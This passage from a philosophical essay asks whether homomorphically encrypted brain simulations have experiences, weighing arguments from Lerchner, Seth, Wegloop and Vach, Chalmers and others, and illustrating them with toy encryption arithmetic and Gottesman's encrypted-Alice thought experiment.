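Much of this argument predates Lerchner's paper. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) traces it to Alfred Korzybski's 1933 dictum that the map is not the territory, and to John Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm does not get anyone wet. Lerchner's own example is a computer that simulates photosynthesis without making any glucose. But as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out, a simulated calculator is a real calculator. The photosynthesis example supports the argument only if experience is more like glucose than like arithmetic, which functionalists deny.

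### Whether symbols need someone to read them

Lerchner is right that labels depend on people. The same component can count as computing either AND or OR, depending on the labels they choose. But a functionalist may not need the labels. Countless arrangements of molecules give a gas the same pressure, and a piston responds the same way to all of them, whether or not anybody has grouped them together. Similarly, 2.0 and 2.1 volts have nearly the same effect on the next transistor. Lerchner accepts this much and calls it discretization. A functionalist can then say that experience depends on which stable states lead to which others, regardless of how people label them.

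The melody example is also less worrying for a computer than for a device that only plays one sequence. A computer would have done different things if its inputs had been different, and these facts rule out most of the rival interpretations. They may not rule out all of them. (Wegloop and Vach make a related argument using ambiguous encryption.)

Bishop and Nasuto consider philosophers such as Gualtiero Piccinini, who treat computation as a real property of physical mechanisms. They object that somebody still has to choose which states to distinguish and where the system ends. This objection is fair, since no law of physics determines whether a computer's power supply is part of the computer. But anyone who thinks experience belongs to a physical object also has to say where the object ends and which processes inside a skull belong to the experience.

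Lerchner also argues that what a machine's symbols mean has no effect on what it does, because a logic gate switches when its voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. But a nerve cell fires because charged particles cross its membrane, and that explanation doesn't refer to pain either. Lerchner answers that in a living creature the pain consists of physical events like these, so it can cause things. That may be true, but a functionalist can say that a simulated person's pain likewise consists of physical events in the chip. Lerchner's analysis of symbols can't settle which of them is right. At most, it shows that whether a machine is in pain can't depend on anyone's choice of labels.

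### A law of nature without file formats

*If digital computers are conscious, they are conscious at the hardware level* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, is partly a reply to Lerchner. It accepts his premises but takes the panpsychist view that everything is conscious to some degree. On this account, a chip may well have experiences, but we have no reason to expect them to resemble those of the person it simulates.

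The author argues that a theory of consciousness must supply a translation function, a single rule that matches any physical state, whether of a brain, a chip or anything else, to the experience that goes with it. The author's provisional example matches experience to the topology of the electromagnetic field within a bounded region, roughly the features of the field's shape that survive stretching and bending. It builds on Pockett's *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process* (2017), which identifies consciousness with certain patterns in the field.

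A rule that identified the simulated person would have to do much more. It would have to get from fields to voltages, from voltages to bits, from bits to numbers, and from numbers to the parts of a mind, and it would also have to work for brains. For fractional numbers, the step from bits to numbers uses IEEE 754, a format that engineers agreed on for convenience. The author thinks that if a theory of consciousness has to include this format, "something has gone terribly wrong". A law of nature should be simpler and less arbitrary, so we should expect experience to depend on the hardware, not the program.

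The author proposed making this precise with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of weighing hypotheses that favours those that shorter programs can express. Abram Demski, a computationalist, wrote up the argument in *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* and rejected it. One commenter on his post imagined someone whose mind keeps moving from one material to another while the program stays the same. The commenter thought a physicalist theory would need a new clause for each material, whereas a computationalist theory would only need to find the program again. But this assumes the person's experience stays the same throughout. The electromagnetic rule needs no new clauses, because it predicts that the experience changes with every move.

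Functionalists have a better answer: their law doesn't need to mention file formats. The law of gravity can be short because it doesn't list the positions of the planets. A functionalist law could likewise say that experience occurs wherever matter has a certain kind of causal organisation, and treat the number format IEEE 754 as a fact about how some machines come to have it. But functionalists would have to define that organisation precisely enough to include laptops and exclude waterfalls. The essay quotes Michael Johnson, whose work was its main influence, challenging them to list the computations taking place in a cubic millimetre of space. They have no agreed way to do this.

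A commenter on the essay thought that this challenge proves too much, because it applies equally to addition. Nobody can say exactly how far you could alter a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two bits, before it stopped adding, yet it still adds, and the commenter could use one to count sheep. This is a good reply about addition, but the commenter saw that it doesn't carry over easily to experience. Someone counting sheep can decide whether a circuit adds well enough, but whether a mind is in pain isn't up to anyone outside it.

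The simplicity argument gives no special reason to doubt that encrypted minds have experiences. A rule that already has to map electromagnetic fields to a simulated brain would need only one more layer to handle decryption. Anyone convinced by the argument should doubt that any simulated person, encrypted or not, has the experiences they describe.

### Living systems and dedicated circuits

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth reaches a similar conclusion from biology. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, but unlike Lerchner, he does not claim that logic rules out conscious programs. His reason is that computation depends only on the order of steps, while a brain may also depend on their exact timing,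 on continuous electric fields, on chemicals that drift between cells, and on metabolism. In *Only what is alive can be conscious*, he adds that it is probably impossible to separate what a brain does from what it is.

If Seth is right, all three runs probably lack experience because nothing in them is alive. He allows that life need not be based on carbon, and that machines more like brains or organisms would be better candidates. Encryption could matter to him partly because it affects timing. An encrypted simulation does far more work for each simulated moment than an unencrypted one, so it runs much more slowly on the same hardware, which a functionalist would regard as only a delay.

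Functionalists could take a position in between. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, uses the word "enbrainment" for the degree to which dedicated pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of an algorithm. Brains have a fair amount of it, since the visual cortex handles vision from one year to the next. Ordinary computers have very little, because the same processor does every job in turn and data moves around the memory. Shiller suggests that functionalists might require enbrainment because it would prevent people from using contrived decoding maps to attribute minds to walls and waterfalls.

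Shiller does not discuss encryption, but his idea of enbrainment applies to it. An engineer could build a machine with a separate block of circuitry for each part of an encrypted brain simulation. The data inside each block would look random, but the block would always do the same job for the same mind. This machine would have more enbrainment than a laptop running the same simulation unencrypted. A functionalist who required enbrainment might therefore accept some encrypted minds while rejecting most unencrypted ones.

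### How the three runs differ as physical events

On the hardware view, any experience belongs to the chip and not to the simulated person, so encrypting the simulation cannot remove that person's experience. Taylor's firm encrypts its emulated workers so that nobody will experience the work, but on this view the workers would not have experienced it anyway. Encryption might create a different problem for the firm by changing the chip's experience. The chip performs many more operations when the simulation is encrypted, and the bits in memory look random. If experience depends on the electromagnetic field, these differences could matter. Lerchner's version gives less reason to expect such a change, because he says that if a chip were conscious, the cause would be its material properties, whatever algorithm it ran.

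FHE also limits how closely the chip's experience could follow the program. Suppose a machine runs the same encrypted brain simulation twice, once with inputs that amount to torture and once with inputs that amount to a holiday. Without the key, no feasible calculation can tell the two runs apart, and the fields in the chip depend only on the encrypted data and the hardware. Anyone who could feasibly calculate a translation function that gave the torture run a recognisably worse experience could use it to break the encryption. A translation function that is easy to calculate must therefore give practically indistinguishable results for the two runs. If the simulation ran unencrypted, torture and the holiday might feel different to the chip, but the torture would not necessarily feel worse.

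A reversible machine differs physically from an ordinary one because it uses Toffoli gates instead of AND gates and has extra wiring and storage for the bits it keeps. Its fields would have a different shape, so its experience might differ as well. On this view, the absence of erasure is one physical difference among many, and a change in the layout of the wires could matter just as much. Aaronson, by contrast, gives erasure special importance because he requires irreversible traces.

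The hardware view also makes an uncomputed run seem less mysterious. The program has no net effect, and an optimizing compiler could delete both halves, but the run is physically quite different from an idle machine because signals move through the circuits in both halves. On electronic hardware, the machine usually performs the backward half by applying the inverse gates in the opposite order while its clock and power supply carry on as before, so the physics need not run in reverse. If the chip had experiences during the forward half, it would probably have some during the backward half too, and there would be no reason to expect the second set to cancel the first.

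This view gives someone who wants to avoid causing suffering very little guidance. Neither the simulated person's screams nor their contentment is evidence of what the hardware feels. Digital circuits are designed to suppress small electrical disturbances so that they don't flip any bits, so whatever the hardware feels has almost no way to affect what the program reports. The essay treats this as a serious worry.

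### A perfect emulation that talks about experience

A commenter on the hardware-level essay asked about a whole-brain emulation that includes the brain's electromagnetic fields in enough detail for accurate prediction. The simulated neurons and fields would interact just as the real ones do, so the emulated person would talk about having experiences. The commenter then raised the same problem as Aaronson's critics, that if the emulated person has no experiences, our own may not be what makes us talk about them either.

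The reader thought the emulation must either behave differently from the brain or be a philosophical zombie, which the essay's author had said could not exist. The first option seemed hopeless to the reader, because somebody could keep finding where the emulation diverged from the brain and correcting it until they matched.

The author proposed a third option, in which the emulation isn't a zombie, because its hardware has some experience, but that experience has nothing to do with what the emulated person says. Building a digital emulation breaks up the brain's continuous field and scatters the pieces around a machine, which destroys the shapes that made up the original experience. Analogue hardware that kept the same causal layout might preserve them. The author said we know that our own words match our experiences because we have direct access to those experiences.

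This reply answers part of the objection. A field in the brain could be an experience and also cause the person to describe it, while in the emulation a set of numbers causes the description without being an experience. The emulation therefore doesn't show that our own experiences have no effect, just as a smoke machine doesn't show that fires don't produce smoke.

The appeal to direct access is much weaker. The emulated person would make the same appeal, just as sincerely, and would be wrong. If you were the emulation, you would find it as convincing as you do now. Someone could insist that real access differs from simulated access, but the difference would never show up in anything the original person or the emulation thought or said about it, insofar as their thinking consists of the processes that the emulation copies.

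The reader also asked how experience and talk about experience came to match. The author suggested that brains may have evolved to use the electromagnetic field because it computes efficiently, and that a digital computer might struggle to simulate it. This could explain why brains use fields, but not why the fields that make us complain of pain should feel bad. Evolution selects for what a field does, and by assumption something that felt completely different could do the same job. The reader added that if fields do what digital computers can't, experience might still be a computation, but one that needs a more powerful kind of computer.

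Lerchner has the same difficulty when he replies to Chalmers's fading qualia argument. He says that silicon replacements for neurons would copy only their electrical firing and remove the living matter that experience requires, so the qualia would be taken away rather than fade. He compares this to mechanical hearts, which pump blood but do not release a real heart's hormones. But patients can fall ill without those hormones, which is how doctors know that something is missing. In Chalmers's example, nobody, including the patient, could notice anything wrong.

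Functionalists who accept readable digital minds but reject encrypted ones face this problem when a mind is encrypted, whereas people who think experience belongs to the hardware face it earlier, when a person moves from a brain to a computer. The hardware view is more consistent because it needs no separate explanation for encryption, but it implies that every emulated person who describes their feelings is mistaken about them.

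## Whether the state of an encrypted machine fixes which mind it runs

The view that programs can have experiences requires that a machine's physical state determines which program it is running. Encryption seems to undermine this. Suppose the numbers in a machine's memory describe a person at a funeral when decrypted with one key, and the same person at a party when decrypted with another. If nobody has either key, it is hard to see what would make one description correct rather than the other.

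### One set of numbers, two messages

Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, turn this worry into an attempted proof. They imagine a person in a room with a screen, a loudspeaker, a camera and a microphone. A file A determines what the person sees and hears, and a file A* records how they respond. A program P simulates the person if it turns A into the same A*. The argument uses three assumptions:

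- Ψ: if a program gives the same output as a person for the same input, it has the same experience.
- Σ: the experience in a run depends only on the program and its input, and not on how anyone produced that input.
- Φ: a computation creates every experience that someone could interpret it as simulating.

Wegloop and Vach try to show that Ψ leads to a contradiction. Φ is a possible replacement for it, which they also reject.

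Let A be a video of someone asking your name and C a video of a cat playing with yarn. According to Ψ, running P on A produces the experience α that a person would have on being asked their name, and running it on C produces a very different experience β. Wegloop and Vach encrypt A with one key and C with another so that both give the same ciphertext, B. A machine runs the encrypted version of P on B. Decrypting the result with the first key gives the person's answer to the question, and decrypting it with the second gives their reaction to the cat.

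Ψ implies that encrypting A, running the machine and decrypting the result produces α, because the decrypted result is correct. By the same reasoning, doing this with C and the second key produces β. But according to Σ, the experience occurs while the machine runs, and that run is physically the same in both cases. One experience would therefore have to be both α and β. Wegloop and Vach conclude that Ψ is false and that nobody can simulate a particular person's experience.

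They also consider the case where Σ is false and the history of B makes a difference. A random number generator could also have produced B, so they say that it would be unclear which history leads to the desired experience and that simulation would again be impossible. This step is weak because not knowing which history matters doesn't imply that none of them works, and encrypting A in the usual way would be the obvious history to try.

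The encryption itself is simple. The key is a prime number. To encrypt a bit, you add a multiple of the key to it, and to decrypt, you divide by the key and keep the remainder. With keys 3 and 5, four numbers cover every pair of bits:

| Number in memory | Bit with key 3 | Bit with key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

The machine can compute on these numbers without either key. It computes AND by multiplying. For example, 16 × 10 is 160, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 (1 AND 1) and 0 when divided by 5 (1 AND 0). It computes NOT by subtracting the number from 1, and OR with a slightly longer formula. Wegloop and Vach run a small circuit on nine numbers like these and get −1,223,600,000, which decrypts to 1 with key 3 and to 0 with key 5. Both answers are correct for the corresponding inputs. Wegloop and Vach also prove that suitable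 numbers exist for any two prime keys.

### Two computations in the same numbers

The arithmetic is right, but calling it "ambiguous" is misleading, because each number in the table stores two separate bits. Replacing 15 with 10 changes the first bit and leaves the second the same. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 can take any combination of values, and adding or multiplying two numbers adds or multiplies each kind of remainder separately. So the machine is running P twice, once in each kind of remainder, and each multiplication carries out a step of both runs. Nobody could have prepared B deliberately without having both videos.

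A functionalist can therefore answer that the run contains two experiences, α and β. The contradiction arises only if it contains exactly one. Wegloop and Vach themselves point out that their method would allow two video calls at once for the number of steps that one call normally takes. If two callers with different keys are both getting sensible answers, about different things, it is natural to say that they are talking to two people. Ψ then needs a small change: matching output shows that a run contains at least the matching experience, not that it contains nothing else. (Many functionalists would have rejected Ψ anyway, because it considers only outward behaviour.)

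There is also a third run, which Wegloop and Vach don't mention. Every whole number leaves 0 or 1 when divided by 2, and their rules for AND, OR and NOT work on those remainders too. The pattern of odd and even numbers in B is therefore a third input, which nobody chose, and the machine runs P on that as well. If the person's starting brain state is built into P, a third copy of the person is watching something like static. This is strange but not contradictory. The number of runs is also limited, because only the keys 2, 3 and 5 turn all four numbers in the table into bits. Dividing 10 by 7, for example, leaves 3, which isn't a bit.

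### From two minds to minds everywhere

Wegloop and Vach anticipate the answer that there are two minds, which is a case of Φ. They reply that if a computation creates every experience we can interpret it as simulating, then almost everything creates experiences, because we can interpret any physical process as a computation.

Their example is a shaking box of sand. One can choose as many yes-or-no facts about the positions of the grains as there are bits in A, and list them in an order that spells out A. As the sand moves, these facts change at random. Any particular choice of facts is very unlikely to spell out A* later, but there are so many choices that one of them almost certainly will. Under that choice, the sand has turned A into A*, just as the person would. If the files are 100 bits long and there are 200 facts to choose from, there are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose, and each has about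 a one in 10³⁰ chance of spelling out A*.

This method implies that a box of sand simulates nearly everyone. Wegloop and Vach compare the result to Hyper-Panpsychism, their term for the view that every physical process leads to every possible experience. Nobody could then simulate one experience rather than another, so they conclude that Φ doesn't solve the problem with simulation either.

However, the sand differs from the encrypted machine. The interpreter of the sand must see where the grains go before choosing which facts to use. If one bit of A had been different, the sand would not have responded appropriately, and nothing between the start and the end corresponds to the steps of P. By contrast, the keys 3 and 5 are fixed in advance, work for every input, and decrypt every intermediate result. Φ treats the two cases alike only because it puts no limits on what counts as an interpretation.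 With a stricter rule, a functionalist can find two or three minds in the encrypted machine and none in the sand.

Wegloop and Vach's argument succeeds against the view that a single run can contain only one mind. It also leaves open the possibility that an owner who meant to simulate one person could accidentally simulate others. Whether this could happen in practice depends on how real encryption works.

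### What the public data settle

Wegloop and Vach admit that their scheme isn't secure. All its encryptions of 0 are multiples of the key, so anyone who collected a few could work out the key. Secure schemes prevent this by adding small random errors, and many of them rely on a problem called learning with errors.

All the arithmetic in this example is modulo 101, which means we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 100 is next to 0. The secret key is 37. To encrypt a bit, we pick a random number, multiply it by 37, add an error between −2 and 2, and add another 50 if the bit is 1. The ciphertext consists of the random number and the result. To decrypt it, we multiply the random number by 37 and subtract the product from the result. The bit is 0 if the difference is near 0, and 1 if it is near 50.

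The pair (15,1) encrypts 1, because 15 × 37 comes to 50 on the clock, and 1 − 50 leaves 52, about halfway around. The pair (40,65) encrypts 0, because it leaves 100, just below 0. Someone without the key can add the two pairs to get (55,66) without learning either bit. The new pair leaves 51, so it decrypts to 1, the sum of the two bits.

The pair (15,1) could also be an encryption of 0, because the false key 27 leaves 0, which decrypts to 0. If errors of up to 2 are allowed, five of the 101 possible keys decrypt the pair to 1 and five decrypt it to 0. The pair alone therefore does not determine which bit it encrypts.

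A machine that computes on encrypted data also has an evaluation key, made using the secret key. In the toy example, the evaluation key can be two encryptions of 0, the pairs (23,44) and (10,68). Anyone can add these to a ciphertext to disguise it without changing the bit inside. The right secret key must decrypt both pairs to 0.

| Key | What (15,1) leaves | What (23,44) leaves | What (10,68) leaves | Does the key fit? |
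|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 52, so the bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 27 | 0, so the bit would be 0 | 29 | 0 | No |
| 81 | 99, so the bit would be 0 | 100 | 66 | No |

The first published pair rules out key 27, because 29 is not near 0 or 50. It doesn't rule out key 81, but the second pair does. Only key 37 fits both pairs, so given the public data, (15,1) can only be an encryption of 1. Real keys consist of hundreds of numbers or more, and real schemes publish correspondingly more data.

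More generally, in any public-key scheme that always decrypts correctly, the public key and the ciphertext together determine the message. If someone could honestly encrypt either a 0 or a 1 with the same public key and get the same ciphertext, the matching decryption key would have to turn that ciphertext into both 0 and 1, which is impossible. Cryptographers rely on this when they use encryption to commit someone to a choice without revealing it. Practical schemes allow a tiny chance of a decryption error, so in those schemes the message is almost always determined.

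Even without public data, an encrypted mind would be far too long to be ambiguous, since only very short messages can be. In the toy scheme, a false key has about a one in ten chance of leaving a value near 0 or 50 for any given ciphertext. The chance that at least one false key would do so for twenty independent ciphertexts is about one in 10¹⁸, and an encrypted brain would need many more than twenty.

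None of this helps anyone find the key. If you replaced all the machine's data with random numbers, almost certainly no key would fit, and the machine would be running nothing. Only someone with the key could tell this machine from one that was running a mind, but the two are in different states, and the difference settles which one runs the mind. (Some functionalists would say that a map nobody could feasibly find doesn't count.)

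Recent results may affect how hard the key is to find. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack by the AI company Anthropic on some structured versions of learning with errors, which use extra mathematical regularity to save time and space. The attack's running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, but breaking current standards this way would still take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured versions. Many practical FHE schemes use structured versions, so unstructured ones are now the better choice for anyone who wants an encrypted mind to stay unreadable. However, a successful attack would only reveal the existing key, not create a second one that fits equally well.

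### Noise and bootstrapping

The small errors that make these schemes secure also limit how long a machine can compute on encrypted data. Adding two ciphertexts also adds their errors. If a machine adds thirteen encryptions of 0 that each have an error of 2, the total error is 26, which is nearer to 50 than to 0, so the result decrypts to 1. Multiplication makes the errors grow much faster. They would corrupt a brain simulation before it produced any thought.

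Gentry's method removes this noise by running the decryption under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key. This is called bootstrapping. In a scheme like the toy one, the machine would multiply, subtract, and round to 0 or 50, all without access to the unencrypted key. The result is a new encryption of the same bit. Rounding removes the old error, so the new ciphertext contains only the error from the bootstrapping itself. As long as that error leaves room for one more step of the program, the machine can alternate between computing and bootstrapping indefinitely.

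This is a problem for Wegloop and Vach. Their scheme has no errors, so it doesn't need bootstrapping, and their machine does the same thing whichever key encrypted the input. Their claim that the funny cat and the question about your name share a single run depends on this. A machine that bootstraps uses data made from one particular secret key, so a different key would have meant different data and a different run.

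The bootstrapping data would also have to make sense when decrypted with a rival key. Where those data are an encryption of the secret key under itself, decrypting them with the rival key would have to yield the rival key, which won't happen by accident. An engineer could deliberately run two minds in one machine, since many schemes use a version of the Chinese remainder theorem to pack several values into one ciphertext, but then the machine really would be running both.

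### One-time pads and Putnam's rock

With one kind of encryption, the one-time pad, a ciphertext fits every message of the same length. The key is a random string of bits as long as the message, and you encrypt by flipping the message's bits wherever the key has a 1. If the ciphertext is 1010, the key 0110 gives the message 1100, and the key 1111 gives 0101. Every other four-bit message also has a key that produces it. An encrypted brain scan could therefore be decrypted, with a different key, into a scan of someone else's brain or a text of the same length.

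Nobody can run a brain while it is encrypted with a one-time pad, because someone without the pad can add encrypted bits together but can't carry out AND on them. So although a stored ciphertext may fail to fix its contents, this doesn't show that a running machine can fail to fix its program.

Putnam's version of the waterfall argument uses a rock, and it works much as a one-time pad does. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets it out before replying to it. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an abstract machine that alternates between states A and B. The rock's exact physical state is always changing and never repeats. Call its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and its states in the other minutes B. The rock has now gone through ABABABA, as the abstract machine would. With other labels, it goes through any other sequence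 you like. (In Searle's version, the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar.)

Putnam's list of labels is as long as the history it interprets, just as a one-time pad is as long as its message, and he chooses the labels after seeing what the rock did. The same method assigns a mind to the sand in Wegloop and Vach's box.

Chalmers replies that a machine has to do more than pass through the right sequence of states. Whenever it is in a state that counts as A, it must reliably go on to one that counts as B, even if a passing lorry shakes the rock. This also applies to states it never enters. If the abstract machine goes from C to D, the physical one must be built so that it would go from C to D if it were in C, even if it spends the whole seven minutes alternating between A and B.

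These two conditions are easy to meet. Chalmers shows that any object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where you set it would implement every abstract machine that takes no input. The clock provides a sequence of states to label as the machine's run, and the dial's other settings provide more sequences to label as the machine states that didn't occur in that run. He concludes that abstract machines without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because a mind must be able to respond differently to different things.

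Adding inputs does less than expected to fix which computation a machine runs. Suppose a device outputs 0 for every input. If it also has a dial and a record of all its inputs, its states can be labeled so that it counts as testing whether each input is prime and then outputting 0 either way. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but accepts it for machines whose states have no parts.

Chalmers's solution is to divide each total state into parts. A brain has billions of neurons, and what each one does depends on what particular others were doing. Chalmers requires the physical system to have a separate region for each part of the abstract state, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies, for every combination of states they could be in. Very few physical systems would meet this requirement for a program as complicated as a mind.

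### Whether an encrypted run meets the conditions

An encrypted run meets these conditions if the scheme encrypts each bit separately. Every bit of the simulated brain state then has its own ciphertext in its own part of the memory, and a single key decrypts them all. The machine moves from an encryption of any brain state to an encryption of the right next state, and this holds even for states the person never enters and inputs the machine never receives. Rare decryption errors don't change this much, since Chalmers allows that a transition may need to happen only in most circumstances.

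The key maps an enormous number of ciphertexts with no visible similarity to the same brain state. Some people have objected that Putnam's labels group states unnaturally, and they could make the same objection here. Chalmers doesn't, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural groupings that could support it. He relies instead on the causal connections, which encryption preserves.

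Some schemes pack many bits into one ciphertext to save time. The bits then no longer have separate regions of memory, so the machine fails Chalmers's test if we take it literally. It is hard to believe that saving time this way could remove somebody's experience. Chalmers mentions alternatives to requiring separate regions. One would be to require only that each bit could have been different while the others stayed the same. Packed bits meet that requirement, and so do the two sets of bits in Wegloop and Vach's scheme.

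The conditions don't guarantee that a machine runs only one mind, even without encryption. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes an electronic gate with two inputs. Its output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, below 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 otherwise. If we read everything above 5 volts as a 1, the gate computes AND. If we read everything above 2.5 volts as a 1, it computes OR. Both readings are reliable, and both would still have been correct if the inputs had been different. Shagrir argues that a machine built from such gates could run two equally complicated programs at once. If running the right program is enough for a mind, such a machine could run two minds.

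Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter might have more than one mind, giving the example of a powerful future computer that runs two AI programs at once. Shagrir finds this much more troubling, because the extra minds would be deluded and would have no effect on anything. Such an existence would be wretched, but that is no reason to think nobody has it. Jessica Taylor, replying to a comment on *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, also allows that there may be several equally good maps from physics to minds, in which case the uncertainty might reduce to a choice among them.

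This kind of ambiguity exists with or without encryption. Someone with the right key could still swap the labels in the toy scheme, reading values near 50 as 0 and values near 0 as 1. A functionalist who has an answer for Shagrir's gates can use it here too.

A more basic objection is that Chalmers's conditions depend on what the machine would have done in circumstances that never arose, and it isn't obvious why this should affect experience. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the claim, weaker than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an abstract machine running a particular program. If experience requires only such a sequence, the box of sand is conscious after all.

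Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Suppose someone blocks a connection in an inactive part of your brain. You would now respond differently in some situation, but that situation doesn't come up. Your experience probably wouldn't change. Yet if someone blocked enough of these connections, you would no longer meet Chalmers's conditions.

An encrypted machine has few inactive parts to block, because it has to work through the whole program whatever the data. Where an ordinary program would choose between two steps, the encrypted version carries out both and multiplies the unwanted result by an encrypted 0. Maudlin's puzzle still applies, because someone could instead replace a working gate with a recording of the outputs it was about to produce, and the rest of the machine would carry on as before. A functionalist who accepts Chalmers's conditions has to say that replacing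 every gate in this way would end the experience, although no single replacement seems to make a difference. The same difficulty arises for an unencrypted program.

### Whether decryption could do the conscious work

Celene's blog post *contra scott alexander (?)* (2026) and the discussion below it raise a different possibility, that the machine's state may not fix which mind it runs because part of the mind is in the decryption. The post quotes a thought experiment by Autumn Russell about an AI program running under FHE, with inputs and outputs that look like noise. If the program has experiences, Russell asks, "does it feel like it's having a seizure all the time?"

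The state of an encrypted machine probably doesn't fix which mind it runs, if the key gives the right reading of that state. One commenter on the post pointed out that a language model receives something like voltages in a graphics chip but need not feel them as voltages. Similarly, an encrypted program receives a question or a picture as random-looking numbers. Anyone who says it experiences the numbers has applied a different decoding map, under which the machine isn't running the program.

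Celene thought that if an encrypted system is conscious, the consciousness must belong to the encrypted computation, since merely decrypting some text probably doesn't produce any. Another commenter disagreed, because you can always invent a "decryption" procedure that does all the computation itself and gets whatever result you want from an arbitrary string. In intermediate cases, a machine could run a low-resolution version of a mind and the decryption procedure could fill in the rest, so we can't assume that decryption never does any of the mind's computation.

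The answer in the discussion was that anyone can find the key by guessing and checking. If a wrong key produces nonsense, you could divide the possible keys among an enormous number of small computers, each of which tries its share and discards the failures. The computers don't need much memory or any communication with each other. This supports Taylor's claim about guessing a destroyed key, that the search is too unlike thinking to be the source of the experience.

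The toy scheme makes this answer stronger. You can check a key using only the published encryptions of 0, without looking at the encrypted mind. Somebody could therefore finish the search before anyone had loaded a brain into the machine, and without knowing whose brain it would be, so the search can't contain that person's experiences. After the search, only ordinary decryption remains, and in FHE that is always too short to contain a simulated life.

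Bootstrapping adds another problem for the view that decryption produces consciousness. A machine that bootstraps carries out the decryption procedure repeatedly during the run, though on encrypted data. If that procedure produced consciousness, most of the consciousness would arise inside the machine, long before the owner used the key.

Celene also considered the view that the encrypted run and the decryption produce consciousness only in combination. On that view, decrypting the result with a different key would presumably give the person the experience of a different input. This is true of Wegloop and Vach's scheme, where the other key gives the cat. In learning with errors, a wrong key gives only values scattered between 0 and 100, so there is no alternative input to experience.

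In the commenter's intermediate cases, a machine runs a rough sketch of a mind and the owner's computer fills in the details, so the owner's computer does some of the thinking. These aren't cases of FHE, but they are still puzzling. A functionalist should probably say that some of the experience happens on the owner's computer too, though it is hard to know what it would mean for a single headache to happen partly on one computer and partly on another a hundred years later.

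## Whether an encrypted mind knows things that physics leaves out

If an encrypted machine runs a mind, the numbers in its memory determine what the mind is thinking, but nobody without the decryption key can feasibly work out those thoughts. The mind itself, however, knows whether it is at a funeral or a party. It therefore seems to know something that an observer with every physical fact about the machine and a realistic amount of computing power could never find out. Jessica Taylor has argued that this may mean there is more to reality than physics describes.

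### Alice and the encrypted emails

The clearest example comes from the quantum computing researcher Daniel Gottesman, and Aaronson described it in his 2022 post. Alice has top-secret emails encrypted with FHE. She has the public encryption key but not the decryption key, so decrypting the emails would take her exponential time. Instead, she uploads her brain into an ordinary computer, in a process that destroys the original, and uses the public key to encrypt the program that simulates her. The computer then carries out the encrypted operations that correspond to Alice reading her emails. If encrypted minds have experiences, she experiences reading the emails.

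Alice could also learn the decryption key in schemes that publish an encrypted copy of it. The operator could give her this copy as one more email, and she could read the key and memorise it.

But she can't tell anybody outside. Whatever she says comes out of the machine as ciphertext under the same key, and any feasible way around this would also break the encryption. One reader asked whether the person inside could decrypt herself when she chose. Aaronson replied that this would require program obfuscation, which hides how a program works but leaves its output readable. He thought a known impossibility theorem ruled out a perfectly secure version for anyone who could do general computation.

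Alice can come back if the operator runs everything in reverse, including the step that encrypted her. However, this restores her as she was before she read the emails, so she knows no more than if the operator had restored a backup. The reversal removes everything she learned inside, so physics doesn't have to select which strings of symbols to delete. Another reader had found such a selection suspicious, and thought it should be easy to bring her back with her memory intact if she had read only a blog post. But she would lose that memory too. She could read the post again outside in a few minutes, whereas to read the emails again she would have to go back in.

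### The thesis about quantum computers and physics

Gottesman's example was about the limits of computers. According to the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, a standard quantum computer can efficiently simulate everything in nature. An earlier version made the same claim for ordinary computers. Cianci (2023) recounts in *The Quantum-Extended Church-Turing Thesis in Quantum Field Theory* that it held until Shor's algorithm, which lets quantum computers factor large numbers exponentially faster than the best classical method.

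Black holes seemed to threaten the new version of the thesis too. Susskind (2020), in *Horizons Protect Church-Turing*, argued that somebody falling into a black hole could quickly learn the result of a calculation that no quantum computer can do efficiently. He proposed that the thesis should apply only to observers with access to the boundary of space. In the kind of universe he considered, everything that happens within the boundary, where there is gravity, has an exact equivalent in a theory without gravity on the boundary itself. Translating between the two seems easy for most things, but it seems to take exponential time for the inside of a black hole.

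By 2022, Susskind's thought experiment had replaced the real black hole with a quantum state that encodes the boundary description of some universe with a black hole in it. Alice receives this state and wants to know what is inside the black hole, such as the size of a wormhole. Working this out from the state seems exponentially hard, so she uploads herself to a quantum computer, which combines her with the state in a way that corresponds to placing her in that universe and dropping her into the black hole. Once inside, she can see the answer by looking, but getting it back out would take exponential time, as with the emails.

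Susskind insisted that this did not refute the thesis, which baffled Aaronson until he heard Gottesman's version, in which you encrypt yourself on an ordinary computer. In both cases it is easy to go in and hard to come out with the answer. Few people would say that encrypting yourself refutes a claim about physics, since it involves no new physical phenomenon. From outside, the simulated black hole is also just a quantum computer operating normally, so it doesn't refute the thesis either. Susskind said his view was exactly the same as Gottesman's. The comparison is imperfect because, as Aaronson noticed, a black hole has no short decryption key that would make its contents easy to read.

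### Who has to see the answer

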